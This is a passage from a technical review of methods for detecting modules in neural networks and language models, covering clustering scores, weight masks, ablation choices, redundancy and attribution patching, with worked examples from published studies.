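| Clothing | same class | 8.45 | 8.80 | 0.35 | 4 of 5 |
| Clothing | different classes | 8.64 | 9.05 | 0.41 | 5 of 5 |

Relative to their shuffles, the networks trained on different classes were more clusterable for both digits and clothing. The increase was large for digits and small for clothing, although it was larger for clothing before pruning, from 0.14 to 0.37. The raw n-cut fell for digits, as expected, but rose for clothing. The shuffled clothing networks also had higher n-cuts when the halves differed, so their mix of weight sizes was harder to cluster in any arrangement. Comparing raw n-cuts between networks trained on different data confuses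 that effect with real structure.

The test is limited because the tasks differed in difficulty as well as in structure. Accuracy was 95 per cent on clothing with matching halves and 72 per cent on clothing with different halves. Filan and colleagues also compared only scores. They did not report whether the clusters separated neurons that handle the left half from neurons that handle the right, which would have tested recovery directly.

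A repeat of the experiment used small convolutional networks and put the two pictures in separate input channels. The networks trained on different classes again had slightly lower n-cuts than those trained on matching ones. But only 4 of these 20 networks had a lower n-cut than all their shuffled versions, and none of the 10 pruned ones did. A researcher relying only on n-cut would conclude that most of these networks had no modular organisation. That may be true, or n-cut may have failed to detect it.

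### Tasks with known parts, and weights that serve them

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, searched directly for the weights that each part of a task needs, without clustering. They trained a network on the whole task, froze its weights, and then trained a mask on a single part of the task. The mask has an on–off switch for each weight, and training penalised every switch left on, so only the weights that the part needed should survive. The switches cannot rescale a weight, which makes the mask less likely to add a function that the network did not have. Running the network with only the surviving weights tests whether they are sufficient for the part, and removing them tests whether they are necessary.

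In one experiment, a feed-forward network and an LSTM, a recurrent network with a built-in memory, each received two two-digit numbers and a signal telling it to add or multiply, and had to give the last two digits of the result. The masks for the two operations shared many weights in the input and output layers, which both operations use, and fewer in the hidden layers. With only the addition weights left on, the feed-forward network tended to add even when told to multiply. The LSTM tended to give invalid answers, which suggests it had mixed the operations more thoroughly.

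In the other experiment, the network had to calculate *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, with separate inputs and outputs for the two sums. A single adder used twice would be enough. The table shows the results of keeping only the weights for the first sum, or only the remaining weights. Guessing would give about 1 per cent accuracy.

| Network | Weights left on | Accuracy on *a* + *b* | Accuracy on *c* + *d* |
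|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | those for *a* + *b* | 100% | 1% |
| Feed-forward | all others | 20% | 94% |
| LSTM | those for *a* + *b* | 100% | 1% |
| LSTM | all others | 2% | 100% |

The networks had learned two almost separate adders. The LSTM did so even when it received the two pairs of numbers one after the other and could have used the same weights for both. Weight sharing depended more on the location of the inputs and outputs than on the similarity of the tasks. Sharing was also low when one network learned a series of digit-recognition tasks that differed only in how the pixels were scrambled. Only the first layer had to change between tasks, yet the tasks shared few weights in the later layers until the network ran out of free ones.

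These results show that the parts planted in a task are weaker ground truth than the parts of the network itself. A researcher who assumed that the network must contain one adder would wrongly mark down a measure that found two.

Csordás and colleagues also looked for class-specific weights in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They trained a mask on nine of the ten classes and tested all ten. Accuracy dropped sharply on the missing class and barely changed on the others. Without the weights for aeroplanes, for example, the network misclassified many of them as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds. Hod and colleagues, by contrast, found that removing a cluster of neurons usually damaged the classes more evenly than removing random neurons.

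The two findings are compatible. A single neuron can serve many classes through different weights, so a search over weights can find specialisation that a grouping of whole neurons misses. Training the masks also makes specialisation more likely to appear, because it removes whatever the nine remaining classes do not need. The experiment shows that some weights matter for only one class, but it does not show that those weights form a group with few links to the rest of the network.

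### Planting clusters in the weights

Researchers can also plant structure in the weights. Before training some MLPs, Filan and colleagues gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags at random. They multiplied the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6, which kept the average size of the weights the same. After training and pruning, the digit networks had an n-cut of 5.75, compared with 9.20 for their shuffles and 8.88 for pruned networks that started without this scaling. Accuracy did not fall. This is a useful positive control because the score detected clusters that the team had planted.

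A milder version of the method produced much weaker signs of clustering in convolutional networks. After pruning, the small networks had higher n-cuts on average than their shuffles, and none had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles. The planted clusters may have dissolved during training, or n-cut may be a poor detector of clusters among channels, and the experiment does not show which.

The team also penalised a high n-cut throughout training, using a small MLP and shrunken images of digits. Before pruning, the penalty lowered the average n-cut from 10.02 to 8.93, but shuffling the weights of the penalised networks lowered it further, to 8.14. One penalised network in ten beat all its shuffles, compared with two in ten without the penalty. The raw n-cut can therefore improve while the comparison with shuffles worsens, or the reverse, and the two measures also moved in opposite directions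 for the clothing images. After pruning, the penalised networks did better on both measures, but their accuracy was about four percentage points lower than that of pruned networks trained without the penalty.

None of these experiments tested whether the planted clusters did different jobs.

### Two halves joined by a few links

Béna and Goodman tested this with their two-digit task, in which each half of the network needs only one fact about the other half's digit, whether it is odd or even. The strength of the counterexample depends on the details. The first version, in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), used two sub-networks of 100 neurons each. Each sub-network had all 10,000 possible links among its own neurons and a fraction *p* of the 10,000 possible links to the other.

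The score follows from counting links. The two sub-networks have 20,000 internal links, and another 20,000 × *p* run between them, so the share of links inside the groups is 1/(1 + *p*). With two equal groups, chance would put half the links inside. Subtracting gives

Q = 1/(1 + *p*) − 1/2 = ½(1 − *p*)/(1 + *p*)

Q is 0 when every possible cross-link exists and approaches 0.5 when none do. This Q is calculated from link counts, without weights. The training algorithm kept the number of cross-links fixed but could move them and change their strength. If it made the few remaining cross-links very strong, a Q calculated from weights would be lower than the one reported.

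Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways:

- **Retraining after a bottleneck.** They passed each sub-network's output through a layer of only five neurons, froze everything before it, and retrained the final weights to name one of the digits. A specialised sub-network should allow high accuracy on its own digit and low accuracy on the other.
- **Weight masks.** They searched for the 5 per cent of the network's weights that best recognised one digit, and recorded what share of those weights lay in each sub-network.
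- **Correlation.** They compared a sub-network's activity on pairs of inputs in which one digit stayed the same. In a specialised sub-network, activity should stay similar when its own digit is unchanged, whatever happens to the other.

For each measure, they calculated (own − other)/(own + other), where "own" is a sub-network's score on its own digit and "other" is its score on the other digit. The result is 1 for full specialisation and 0 for equal scores.

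The bottleneck was necessary because, when they retrained the full readout without it, they could decode the digits with excellent accuracy even if the recurrent weights were random and untrained. An ordinary decoding test would therefore have suggested that an untrained sub-network recognised digits. A high decoding score for a group of units in a large model has the same weakness unless the researcher also tests an untrained model.

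The following table converts the Q values at which specialisation changed into numbers of links, using the formula above:

| Q | Share of possible cross-links | Cross-links in each direction | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 18% | about 1,760 | little or none by any measure |
| 0.40 | 11% | about 1,110 | weight-mask measure starts to rise substantially |
| 0.49 | 1% | about 100 | the other two measures start to rise |

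For two equal groups, a Q of 0.35 is 70 per cent of the maximum, yet it went with almost no specialisation.

One reason may be that the sub-networks need to exchange so little information. Béna and Goodman point out that the task requires a message of only one bit and that a task requiring longer messages might shift the pattern. Identifying a digit takes only a little over three bits, so even a hundred links, each carrying a continuous value over several time steps, can transmit the digit's full identity. The task also does not penalise a sub-network for encoding more than it needs. The two measures that involve retraining have limits too, since they depend on choices such as the learning rate.

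### What changed in the 2025 version

In the later version, Béna and Goodman cut the sub-networks to 25 neurons each, enough to solve the task with little capacity to spare. They also replaced the weight masks with ablation. They trained a new readout to identify both digits from the activity of both sub-networks, then silenced one sub-network and recorded which digit the readout identified less accurately. They subtracted chance performance from every score, so a sub-network that can only guess scores 0. The main result held, so it does not depend on the original network size or on one particular set of measures.

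They then varied the conditions to find out when specialisation does appear. Four things affected it.

The first was how separable the inputs were. Specialisation fell when the two digits were more often the same, because knowing one digit revealed much about the other. It rose when the sub-networks received letters from different parts of the alphabet.

Scarce resources also encouraged specialisation. The number of links between the sub-networks mattered most when each saw only its own digit, while their size mattered most when both saw both digits. In the latter case, they specialised when neither was large enough to recognise both digits alone.

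Separate inputs, a shared readout and a narrow bottleneck before the output also increased specialisation. When each sub-network had its own readout and the more confident one decided the answer, one sub-network often ended up making all the decisions while the other supplied it with information. This arrangement scored low on the specialisation measures because the deciding sub-network needed information about both digits. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that dividing the work this way is a kind of specialisation that their measures miss. The measures could detect only the division of labour that the researchers had in mind, which was one digit per sub-network.

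Finally, the researchers measured how specialisation changed over the several steps in which the networks process each input. With many links, specialisation collapsed as soon as the sub-networks began to communicate. With noisy images, it kept falling, because each step brought new information worth sharing. When the digits appeared at random moments, specialisation changed with their timing, and a sub-network with no digit of its own started to represent the other sub-network's digit. A single score for the whole run would average over these changes, and a score from one step would depend on the step chosen.

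A similar problem arises with language models, which process text one token at a time. A group of neurons might do its own job at the start of a document and share a job with other neurons later, and a score averaged over tokens would not show the change.

### Training for a high score

Golechha and colleagues moved the experiment to larger networks by training them directly for a high C, the share of squared weight inside clusters. They arbitrarily divided the neurons into four equal blocks in their existing order and subtracted a multiple of C from the training loss, which rewarded moving weight into the blocks. Starting from clusters found by a clustering algorithm gave slightly better scores at first, but the advantage disappeared during training.

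Only two epochs of further training raised the score C in Pythia-70m from 0.24 to 0.97 with four clusters and from 0.12 to 0.95 with eight. A one-layer transformer trained to add numbers with wrap-around, as on a clock face, solved the task completely with every component fully clusterable. Its number representations closely resembled those that earlier researchers had found in an ordinary transformer, which indicates that it had learned the same algorithm and that the training had rearranged the weights while leaving the computation largely unchanged.

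The team used two interventions to test whether the clusters did different jobs. In the ON test, they silenced all clusters but one to see whether that cluster was sufficient for a class. In the OFF test, they silenced only one cluster to see whether it was necessary.

In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the clusters looked specialised. One was both sufficient and necessary for trucks, and another mostly handled ships and helped with aeroplanes and birds. But an ordinary network divided into four blocks in the same way showed similar specialisation, which means the clusters' specialisation is not good evidence that the training worked. Any block of neurons is likely to matter more for some classes than for others, so uneven damage across classes is not enough to identify a module.

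The language models showed less evidence of specialisation. The team fine-tuned Gemma-1B on chemistry questions sorted into categories and found hardly any specialisation by category in either the modular or the ordinary version. The modular version also did worse on the questions. Modular and ordinary Pythia models behaved alike when the team ran layer 5 with only one cluster or with three.

The GPT-2 results are not good evidence for or against specialisation because three of the reported findings conflict. In the ON test, the team counted how many of the four clusters could each predict an item correctly alone. According to the main text, most items in the modular model could be solved by only one or two clusters, but according to the appendix's description of the same chart, many items could be solved by any of three. In a separate test, about 80 per cent of the items in the modular model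 could not be solved by any single cluster.

The clearest benefit was smaller circuits. For each class, the team used an automated method to delete every connection that the network did not need for that class, and recorded the fraction of weights that remained. In CIFAR-10 networks, the remaining circuits were on average 61 per cent larger in the ordinary network than in the modular one, and the difference was similar on handwritten digits. The links that the training suppressed make up only about 1 per cent or less of the CIFAR-10 network's weights, so their absence cannot explain the difference. Smaller circuits are easier to study, but they can still overlap. The team did not report how many weights the circuits for different classes shared, which matters more for modularity than their size. The team did not try the pruning method on the language models because it takes too much computing.

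Golechha and colleagues suggest that their score may apply at the wrong level of detail. The way they applied it may also explain much of the result, because in the language models they penalised only the matrices into and out of the feed-forward blocks, and attention heads could still carry information between the clusters. The model as a whole could therefore be strongly coupled even with a C of 0.97 in those matrices.

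### Charging for long links

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, imposed a softer constraint, inspired by the cost of long nerve fibres in the brain. They gave every neuron a position in space and added a cost to the training loss:

cost = λ × sum over links of (length × |weight|)

λ sets the strength of the penalty. Every so often, the algorithm also swaps two neurons in the same layer if this shortens the links. A swap takes a neuron's weights with it, so it changes the layout but not the network's function. Unlike Golechha and colleagues, the team did not decide in advance how many modules there should be or which neurons belonged to each.

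One recovery test trained a network to compute two formulas, one using only the inputs *x*₂ and *x*₄ and the other only *x*₁ and *x*₃. The trained network split into two parallel modules, each using the inputs of one formula. On a related task, penalising weights without regard to connection length gave a sparse network but no modules. Success was judged mainly from drawings of the network in which weak links are too thin to see, and no score such as Q was reported.

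A second task shows that a clean drawing can mislead. The network learned addition modulo 59, and its drawing showed three parallel modules that met only near the output. Removing one module cut accuracy from 100 per cent to 15, 29 or 34 per cent, depending on the module. Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting, but the large drops suggest that each module supplies part of the evidence and that the output depends on all three. If each module could find the answer alone, losing one should rarely change the result. The modules had few links between them, yet ablation could not assign a separate function to any of them.

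The division also depended on the random starting weights. When the team added noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to these weights, the resulting network had quite different links to the output, although its modules mostly stayed in the same places. Other random starts gave different patterns, most often with an odd number of modules. The task therefore does not fix the number of modules, so a measure that finds three in one network and five in another may be correct for both.

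The method reduced performance slightly on some tasks and greatly on others. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5 to 98.0 per cent, but the error on one formula rose about tenfold. Every network was small enough to train on a laptop processor within two hours, and Liu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method works at larger scale.

### From small networks to large models

Most of these networks lack the residual stream, shared by every layer, that makes large language models hard to divide into modules. Researchers can also use networks that are more like language models but whose structure is still known. Compilers such as Tracr translate a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the programmer knows what each component computes. Another method, gradient routing, fixes in advance which task each part of a network will specialise in, and Golechha and colleagues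 note that this lets a user selectively remove one ability.

A researcher could run Q, n-cut, C or activation clustering on such networks and compare the resulting groups with the known parts, but none of the six research teams above did this. A compiled network would be an easier test than a trained one, because it has few of the accidental links that training produces. With gradient routing, the researcher would first have to confirm by ablation that each part had learned its assigned task and that no other part had learned it too.

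Tests on small networks are better for refuting a measure than for confirming it. Béna and Goodman's counterexample would stand whatever the results from larger models, though a high Q and separate jobs might occur together more often in those models. The success of Watanabe and colleagues shows only that their method works when three jobs share nothing, whereas the skills of a language model overlap a great deal. Writing a contract and summarising one, for example, both need grammar and legal vocabulary.

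Béna and Goodman's results support conflicting predictions about how modular a large language model might be. In their two-digit network, overlapping inputs and plentiful links both reduced specialisation. A language model has similar conditions, because real text mixes topics and skills, and the residual stream gives every layer a wide channel to later ones. But scarce resources increased specialisation, and a language model has to fit very many features into a limited number of dimensions. An experiment with two sub-networks and two digits cannot show which effect is stronger in a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons.

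The closest evidence from these studies comes from Golechha and colleagues, whose language models showed little specialisation after training for a high C. However, they started from fully trained models and trained them further only briefly. Those models had already organised their abilities, so the extra training may have moved the weights into blocks without reorganising those abilities. Training a language model from the start with the same penalty would show whether the blocks can specialise when abilities and connections develop together.

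## Ablation as the reference standard, and its faults

Golechha and colleagues chose the blocks in their language models, but they still had to switch blocks off to find out what each one did. Researchers who study an ordinary large model know even less, because nobody planted any structure in it. They usually check proxies against ablation because it is an intervention, and claims about modules need that kind of evidence. Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that neural networks are well suited to interventions because researchers can read and change any value in the computation.

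The basic measurement is the damage from ablating a set of units A:

Δ(A) = loss with A ablated − loss with the model intact

Some researchers measure the fall in accuracy instead of the rise in loss. Either way, the result depends on what the researcher substitutes for the removed activity.

### Choosing a replacement

Ablating a neuron means replacing its activation with another number, because later layers still need an input. Zero ablation uses 0, on the assumption that 0 means "absent". This is reasonable for sparse autoencoder features, which are 0 on most tokens, but Mueller notes that researchers otherwise tend to regard it as unprincipled. Suppose a neuron's activation always lies between 9 and 11. Setting it to 0 removes a constant that later layers rely on, so the damage could be large even if the variation around 10 carries no useful information.

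Mean ablation replaces a neuron's activation with its average over many texts, which keeps the constant part and removes the variation. It assumes that the rest of the network can handle the average. Mueller borrows a counterexample from Neel Nanda, in which the joint activations of two neurons always lie on a circle. Their average is the centre of the circle, which the pair never reaches on any input. Later layers may then fail because the input is strange rather than because information is missing.

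Counterfactual replacement, a form of activation patching, inserts a unit's activation from one prompt into a run on another prompt that calls for a different answer. For example, the verb should be "is" after "The manager" and "are" after "The managers". If inserting a unit's activation from the second prompt into a run on the first makes the model more likely to predict "are", the unit carries information about number. The inserted value is realistic, but the method detects only what differs between the two prompts. A neuron that the model needs to produce any verb might have the same activation on both prompts, so swapping its activation would change nothing.

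In mixture-of-experts models, researchers must also choose how to remove an expert. Engmann and colleagues replaced an expert's output with zero. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, instead barred the router from choosing certain experts, so it sent the tokens to others. Rerouting therefore leaves out any damage that the other experts can make up for.

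A finding is more credible if it does not depend on the kind of replacement used. Han and colleagues mainly used counterfactual replacement and got similar results with the other two kinds.

### Random units and other tasks

Removing enough units will harm almost any model, so damage to a task is weak evidence that the units specialise in it. Hod and colleagues made the test more informative by comparing the damage with that from removing an equal number of random units in the same layers. The layers need to match because the effect of removing a unit can depend heavily on its layer. In OLMoE, Engmann and colleagues found that removing a single expert moved the residual stream about 40 times as far in the last layer as in the first.

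The other control is to test the ablated model on other tasks. The results form a damage matrix, with a row for each ablated group and a column for each task. Here is an invented example, with damage in nats:

| Ablated units | Arithmetic | Translation | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Group 2 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Group 3 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Random units, equal number | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

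Group 3 is no different from random units. Group 2 does far more harm than random units, but it harms every task, so it is probably something that the whole model needs. Only Group 1 looks like a module for a particular job. The selectivity ratio expresses this as a number:

selectivity ratio = damage to the group's own task / damage to other tasks

The denominator can be the average damage to the other tasks or the worst. For Group 1, the ratio is 8 with the average and 6 with the worst. But if ablating a group causes 0.60 damage to its own task, 0.40 to one other task and none to eight more, the ratio is 13.5 with the average and only 1.5 with the worst. An average over many tasks can therefore hide a strong dependence between two of them.

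Salomone and colleagues applied both controls to Command A+, a model with 128 experts per layer. They used routing records to choose 16 experts for each of six subjects. They required the damage from ablating each group to exceed the average for about ten random sets of 16 experts by at least two standard deviations. They also required a selectivity ratio of at least 3, meaning that the damage to the group's own subject had to be at least three times the worst damage to a comparable subject.

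The experts for Arabic passed both tests. Removing them raised the loss on Arabic text by 1.80 nats, against a threshold of 0.64 from the random sets, and the largest side effect was an increase of 0.43 nats on English. The experts for Chinese passed only the first test. Removing them raised the loss by 0.63 nats on Chinese and 0.37 on English. The experts for general reasoning failed the first test, because removing them raised the loss by 0.10 nats and the threshold was 0.19. Without the random sets, that 0.10 might have been mistaken for an effect. The threshold is rough, since ten draws give only an approximate estimate of the spread.

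### Formal tests on known and discovered circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned such comparisons into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits. A circuit in their study is a set of connections among attention heads and feed-forward blocks that supposedly carries out one task. They knew the correct circuit in two cases because the compiler Tracr had built the network from a program. Earlier researchers had found the other four in trained transformers. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function. The indirect-object circuit completes "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The greater-than circuit predicts that a war that began in 1973 ended in a later year.

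Three of the tests were strict:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit alone should score better than the full model about as often as it scores worse.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit is gone, the scores of the remaining network should be unrelated to those of the full model on the same prompts.
- **Minimality.** Removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers had added to it.

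| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr (both) | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

The Tracr results are a useful check on the tests, because the researchers knew the right answers and the tests gave them. But passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than failing it. Both tests assume a circuit is good unless the evidence shows otherwise, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real fault.

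An easier test compared the damage from removing each discovered circuit with the damage from removing 100 random circuits of the same size. For a circuit to pass, removing it had to do more damage than removing at least 90 per cent of random circuits, with 95 per cent confidence, which meant at least 96 of the 100. All four circuits passed when the random circuits contained only connections from outside the discovered circuit, but the docstring circuit failed when they were drawn from the whole model. Passing against random units from outside a group shows that the group matters more than the rest of the model, while passing against random units from the whole model shows that a randomly chosen group is unlikely to matter as much.

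The kind of ablation also changed the results. With counterfactual replacement, replacing the whole indirect-object or greater-than circuit did more damage than replacing everything in the model. This did not happen with zero ablation. The reason is probably that replacing everything produces the model's normal answer to the second prompt, whereas replacing a part mixes signals from two prompts. Shi and colleagues conclude that a circuit's quality cannot be judged only by the damage from removing it. Their minimality results support this, since the greater-than circuit kept its performance after losing about half of its connections.

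### When two parts can do the same job

Redundancy is a more serious problem because neither control detects it. Suppose A and B are identical parts, and either can do a job alone. Ablating either one leaves the loss unchanged, while ablating both raises it by 1, so ablating one part at a time would make both look dispensable.

The interaction between two parts measures how far their joint damage departs from the sum of the separate damages:

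interaction = Δ(A and B) − Δ(A) − Δ(B)

For the two identical parts, it is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. Other arrangements give other values:

| Arrangement | Δ(A) | Δ(B) | Δ(A and B) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B do separate jobs | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Either can do the same job | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A feeds B, and the job needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| A stops B from doing harm | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

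The interaction, like the score that Bolshim and Kugaevskikh derive from second derivatives, does not measure coupling. If the two redundant parts share no connection, their coupling is 0 although their interaction is 1. In the third arrangement, B depends completely on A's output, yet the interaction is negative. To measure coupling, a researcher has to ablate A and record B's activity, not only the model's loss.

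That recording also distinguishes two kinds of redundancy, which Mueller illustrates with rocks thrown at a bottle. In the first, Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit the bottle at the same moment. In the second, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle if hers had missed. The second kind has been found in language models, where some attention heads become active only after a researcher ablates others. If the backup makes up for only part of the loss, ablating single components finds the main one but misses the backup, so the researcher has to remove the main component and search again. When both components work at once, nothing indicates where to look for the partner.

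Mueller argues that redundancy gives ablation low recall, meaning that it finds only some of the components that cause a behaviour. One sign of redundancy is that engineers can delete many of a model's weights without much loss of performance. Another is that OLMoE's performance hardly drops when Engmann and colleagues remove seven of the eight active experts in an early or middle layer.

It is unclear how many causes ablation misses. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated the simultaneous kind in a large language model, and that the effects of components usually add up, so each should have a measurable effect of its own. But researchers often keep only effects above a threshold. If ten neurons contribute 0.1 each and the threshold is 0.15, the search discards all ten, though together they contribute 1. Mueller also rejects the argument that a faster search justifies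 missing a few components. Models may encode some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others, which would bias the search against the more redundant kinds.

Mueller's remedies are to test on more varied texts, use more varied interventions and search over combinations of components. For example, a neuron for geographical terms and one for political terms may both help a model predict the names of countries and look interchangeable on a narrow dataset, but broader texts would show the difference between them. Researchers can also raise a component's activity where it is normally low and see whether the behaviour appears. This can reveal that a component is sufficient for the behaviour even when the model can produce it without that component.

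Biological brains pose the same difficulty. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. When neuroscientists briefly silenced a planning area in one half of the brain, activity there soon returned to the pattern that predicted the movement. When they silenced the area in both halves, the pattern did not return before the wait ended. The two halves were partly redundant. Unlike the identical parts above, they were also coupled, since the intact half restored the other.

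Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, found the last arrangement in the table in a network of 19 neurons. An evolutionary algorithm had developed the network to play the arcade game Space Invaders, and it scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play. Silencing neuron 0 made little difference, but cutting its connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection.

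Neuron 0 selects "no action". It inhibits itself through a self-connection, which lets other actions win. Without that connection, input from another neuron drives neuron 0 so strongly that the player freezes. Cutting that input as well restores the score. The first cut therefore lowered the score by releasing activity that the self-connection had suppressed, not by removing a skill. Fakhar and Hilgetag also removed elements in many random combinations and averaged each element's effect on the score to estimate its Shapley value. By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important neuron. The number of combinations doubles with every added element, so they had to sample them even for this network.

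Measuring only the final output also hides links inside a network. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who ducks to avoid a falling boulder. The boulder causes the ducking, and the ducking saves the hiker's life, but the boulder does not. Similarly, component A may strongly affect component B, and B may strongly affect the output, while ablating A leaves the output unchanged. Mueller therefore measured effects in Pythia-70m on a learned feature that responds to ordered lists, instead of on the model's prediction. An earlier analysis had left the origin of this feature unexplained. The new one traced it back through features for increasing sequences, then sequences of numbers in any order, and then single numbers.

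### Which claims an ablation supports

The refusal example from Joshi and colleagues showed that an intervention can succeed without identifying *the* mechanism, partly because another set of components might work as well. A successful intervention also does not show that the components are necessary, since it can push a model towards an answer through a route that the model does not need in ordinary use.

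Joshi and colleagues define necessity for a particular prompt, as the claim that the output would have been different without the component. Researchers can rerun the prompt with the component ablated, so the hard part is specifying what stays fixed. If a backup would take over, the component counts as necessary only if the researcher freezes the backup. Ameisen and colleagues held attention patterns fixed, so they tested a different claim from researchers who let every later layer respond.

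In a pilot study of 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues classified 186 claims by their evidence and wording. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed, though this figure depends on how annotators interpreted ordinary verbs. A typical example was an activation-patching result described as showing that a component "encodes" something. They attribute the mismatch more to unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

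### The Donkey Kong transistors

Even a perfectly selective ablation can mislead. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and the Atari games console. Engineers understand this chip completely, and a simulation reproduces each of its 3,510 main transistors. For each of three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall), Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the game still drew its first frame.

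| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

The 186 transistors in the second row each stopped one game and left the other two unharmed, so their selectivity ratio is infinite. Jonas and Kording say it would be "grossly misleading" to call some of them Donkey Kong transistors, because they implement simple functions such as addition. According to *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), they carry out generic steps that one program uses and another does not. A fourth game might well need them too.

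The error comes from the choice of tasks. Comparing the 186 with random transistors would not reveal it, since random ones would rarely show such a clean pattern. The chip's real modules include its registers, instruction decoder and arithmetic unit, and most games need all of these. Disabling the arithmetic unit would probably stop every game, so a researcher using a damage matrix with games as columns would reject a real module and accept a scattering of unrelated transistors. The same could happen in a language model if its parts do jobs such as copying a word or tracking whether a subject is plural, while the researcher tests it on law and chemistry.

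Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would mean more if the processor repeated one operation, such as the same sum, at every step. But this requires knowing which operations to isolate. They say they could have searched for adders if they had known that the chip contained them, and *The Giant Hippocampus* likewise concludes that the study's problem was a lack of theory about which structures do what, not a lack of data. The type of lesion may also matter. Forcing a transistor on hardly disturbs one that is already on most of the time, so some of the 1,565 transistors that seemed dispensable might have proved necessary under a different type of lesion.

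Jonas and Kording argue that a processor should be easier to analyse than a brain because it is simpler and fully accessible, so methods that fail on it deserve suspicion. They accept the usual objection that a brain is not a processor, since the chip is designed, has far fewer connections per element and lacks the redundancy of living tissue, and they warn against generalising from the chip. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) mentions the same objection but still recommends testing methods on systems that researchers fully understand, even trivial ones.

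Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes trained networks as a better test bed than a microprocessor, since they resemble brains more closely and learn their own solutions. But single lesions also misled Fakhar and Hilgetag in a neural network, in an experiment they ran partly to follow up the microprocessor study. The microprocessor study is weaker evidence against ablating whole groups of units, a method that Jonas and Kording concede might localise functions roughly. It also used only three tasks, each scored pass or fail, whereas a language model can be tested on hundreds of tasks with graded scores.

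Lindsay also sees a drawback in ground truth. Researchers who already know the answer may credit a method with finding it when their own knowledge guided them there. Lindsay prefers to use the method to form a hypothesis about how the network works, then test it with new experiments. For a supposed module, the researcher would predict which tasks an ablation will harm, including tasks not used to find the module, before running the ablation. Salomone and colleagues followed part of this procedure by fixing their six groups of experts, and the subject each should affect, before they ablated anything.

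## Task circuits and domain-selective neurons in language models

In 2026 two research teams used ablation to test whether language models use separate neurons for separate abilities, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Han and colleagues concluded that models handle language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning with largely distinct sets of neurons. Armstrong and colleagues looked for neurons devoted to academic subjects such as biomedicine and found none, but did find neurons devoted to particular languages and to computer code. The teams also used different proxies to choose which neurons to ablate, with Han and colleagues using attribution patching and Armstrong and colleagues using average activity.

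### Attribution patching on one sum

One of Han and colleagues' tasks is addition. The prompts "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =" form a minimal pair: they differ by one digit, and their answers are 101 and 102. Counterfactual replacement would show exactly which neurons carry the difference, but it tests one neuron at a time. The largest of their six models has 2.5 million feed-forward neurons, so an exact test would take 2.5 million runs for this pair alone.

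Attribution patching estimates all of these effects together:

1. Run the model on both prompts and record every neuron's activation on the last token before the answer.
2. Choose the quantity to explain, here the model's score for "101" minus its score for "102".
3. Run the backward pass that training uses to adjust weights. It gives each neuron's gradient, the rate at which the chosen quantity changes when that neuron's activation changes slightly.
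4. For each neuron, calculate

score = (activation on 86 + 15 − activation on 86 + 16) × gradient

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the first prompt and 1 on the second, and its gradient is 0.2. Its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4, the estimated amount by which inserting the first activation into the second run would move the model towards answering 101. A neuron that detects the changed digit but doesn't affect the answer has a gradient of 0, so it scores 0. A neuron that strongly affects the answer but has the same activation on both prompts also scores 0. Han and colleagues summed each neuron's scores over all the pairs in a task, usually about a thousand, and kept the neurons with the highest positive totals.

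### How accurate the estimate is

The gradient describes the effect of small changes, so the estimate can be wrong for a change as large as swapping one activation for another.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared the estimated effects of a small transformer's connections with the effects measured by exact replacement. The linear fit was weak, with an R² of 0.27 (1 is perfect), and the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. Still, on two of three tasks, keeping the connections with the highest estimates recovered known circuits better than a slower method based on exact replacement.

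In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found two reasons why attribution patching misses important components. First, the gradient of an attention weight close to 0 or 1 is nearly 0, even if a large change would matter. Second, a component can affect the output by two routes with opposite effects. If these nearly cancel, a small error in estimating one can make the estimated total effect far too low. They recommend checking the top-ranked components by exact replacement and testing random samples of the rest.

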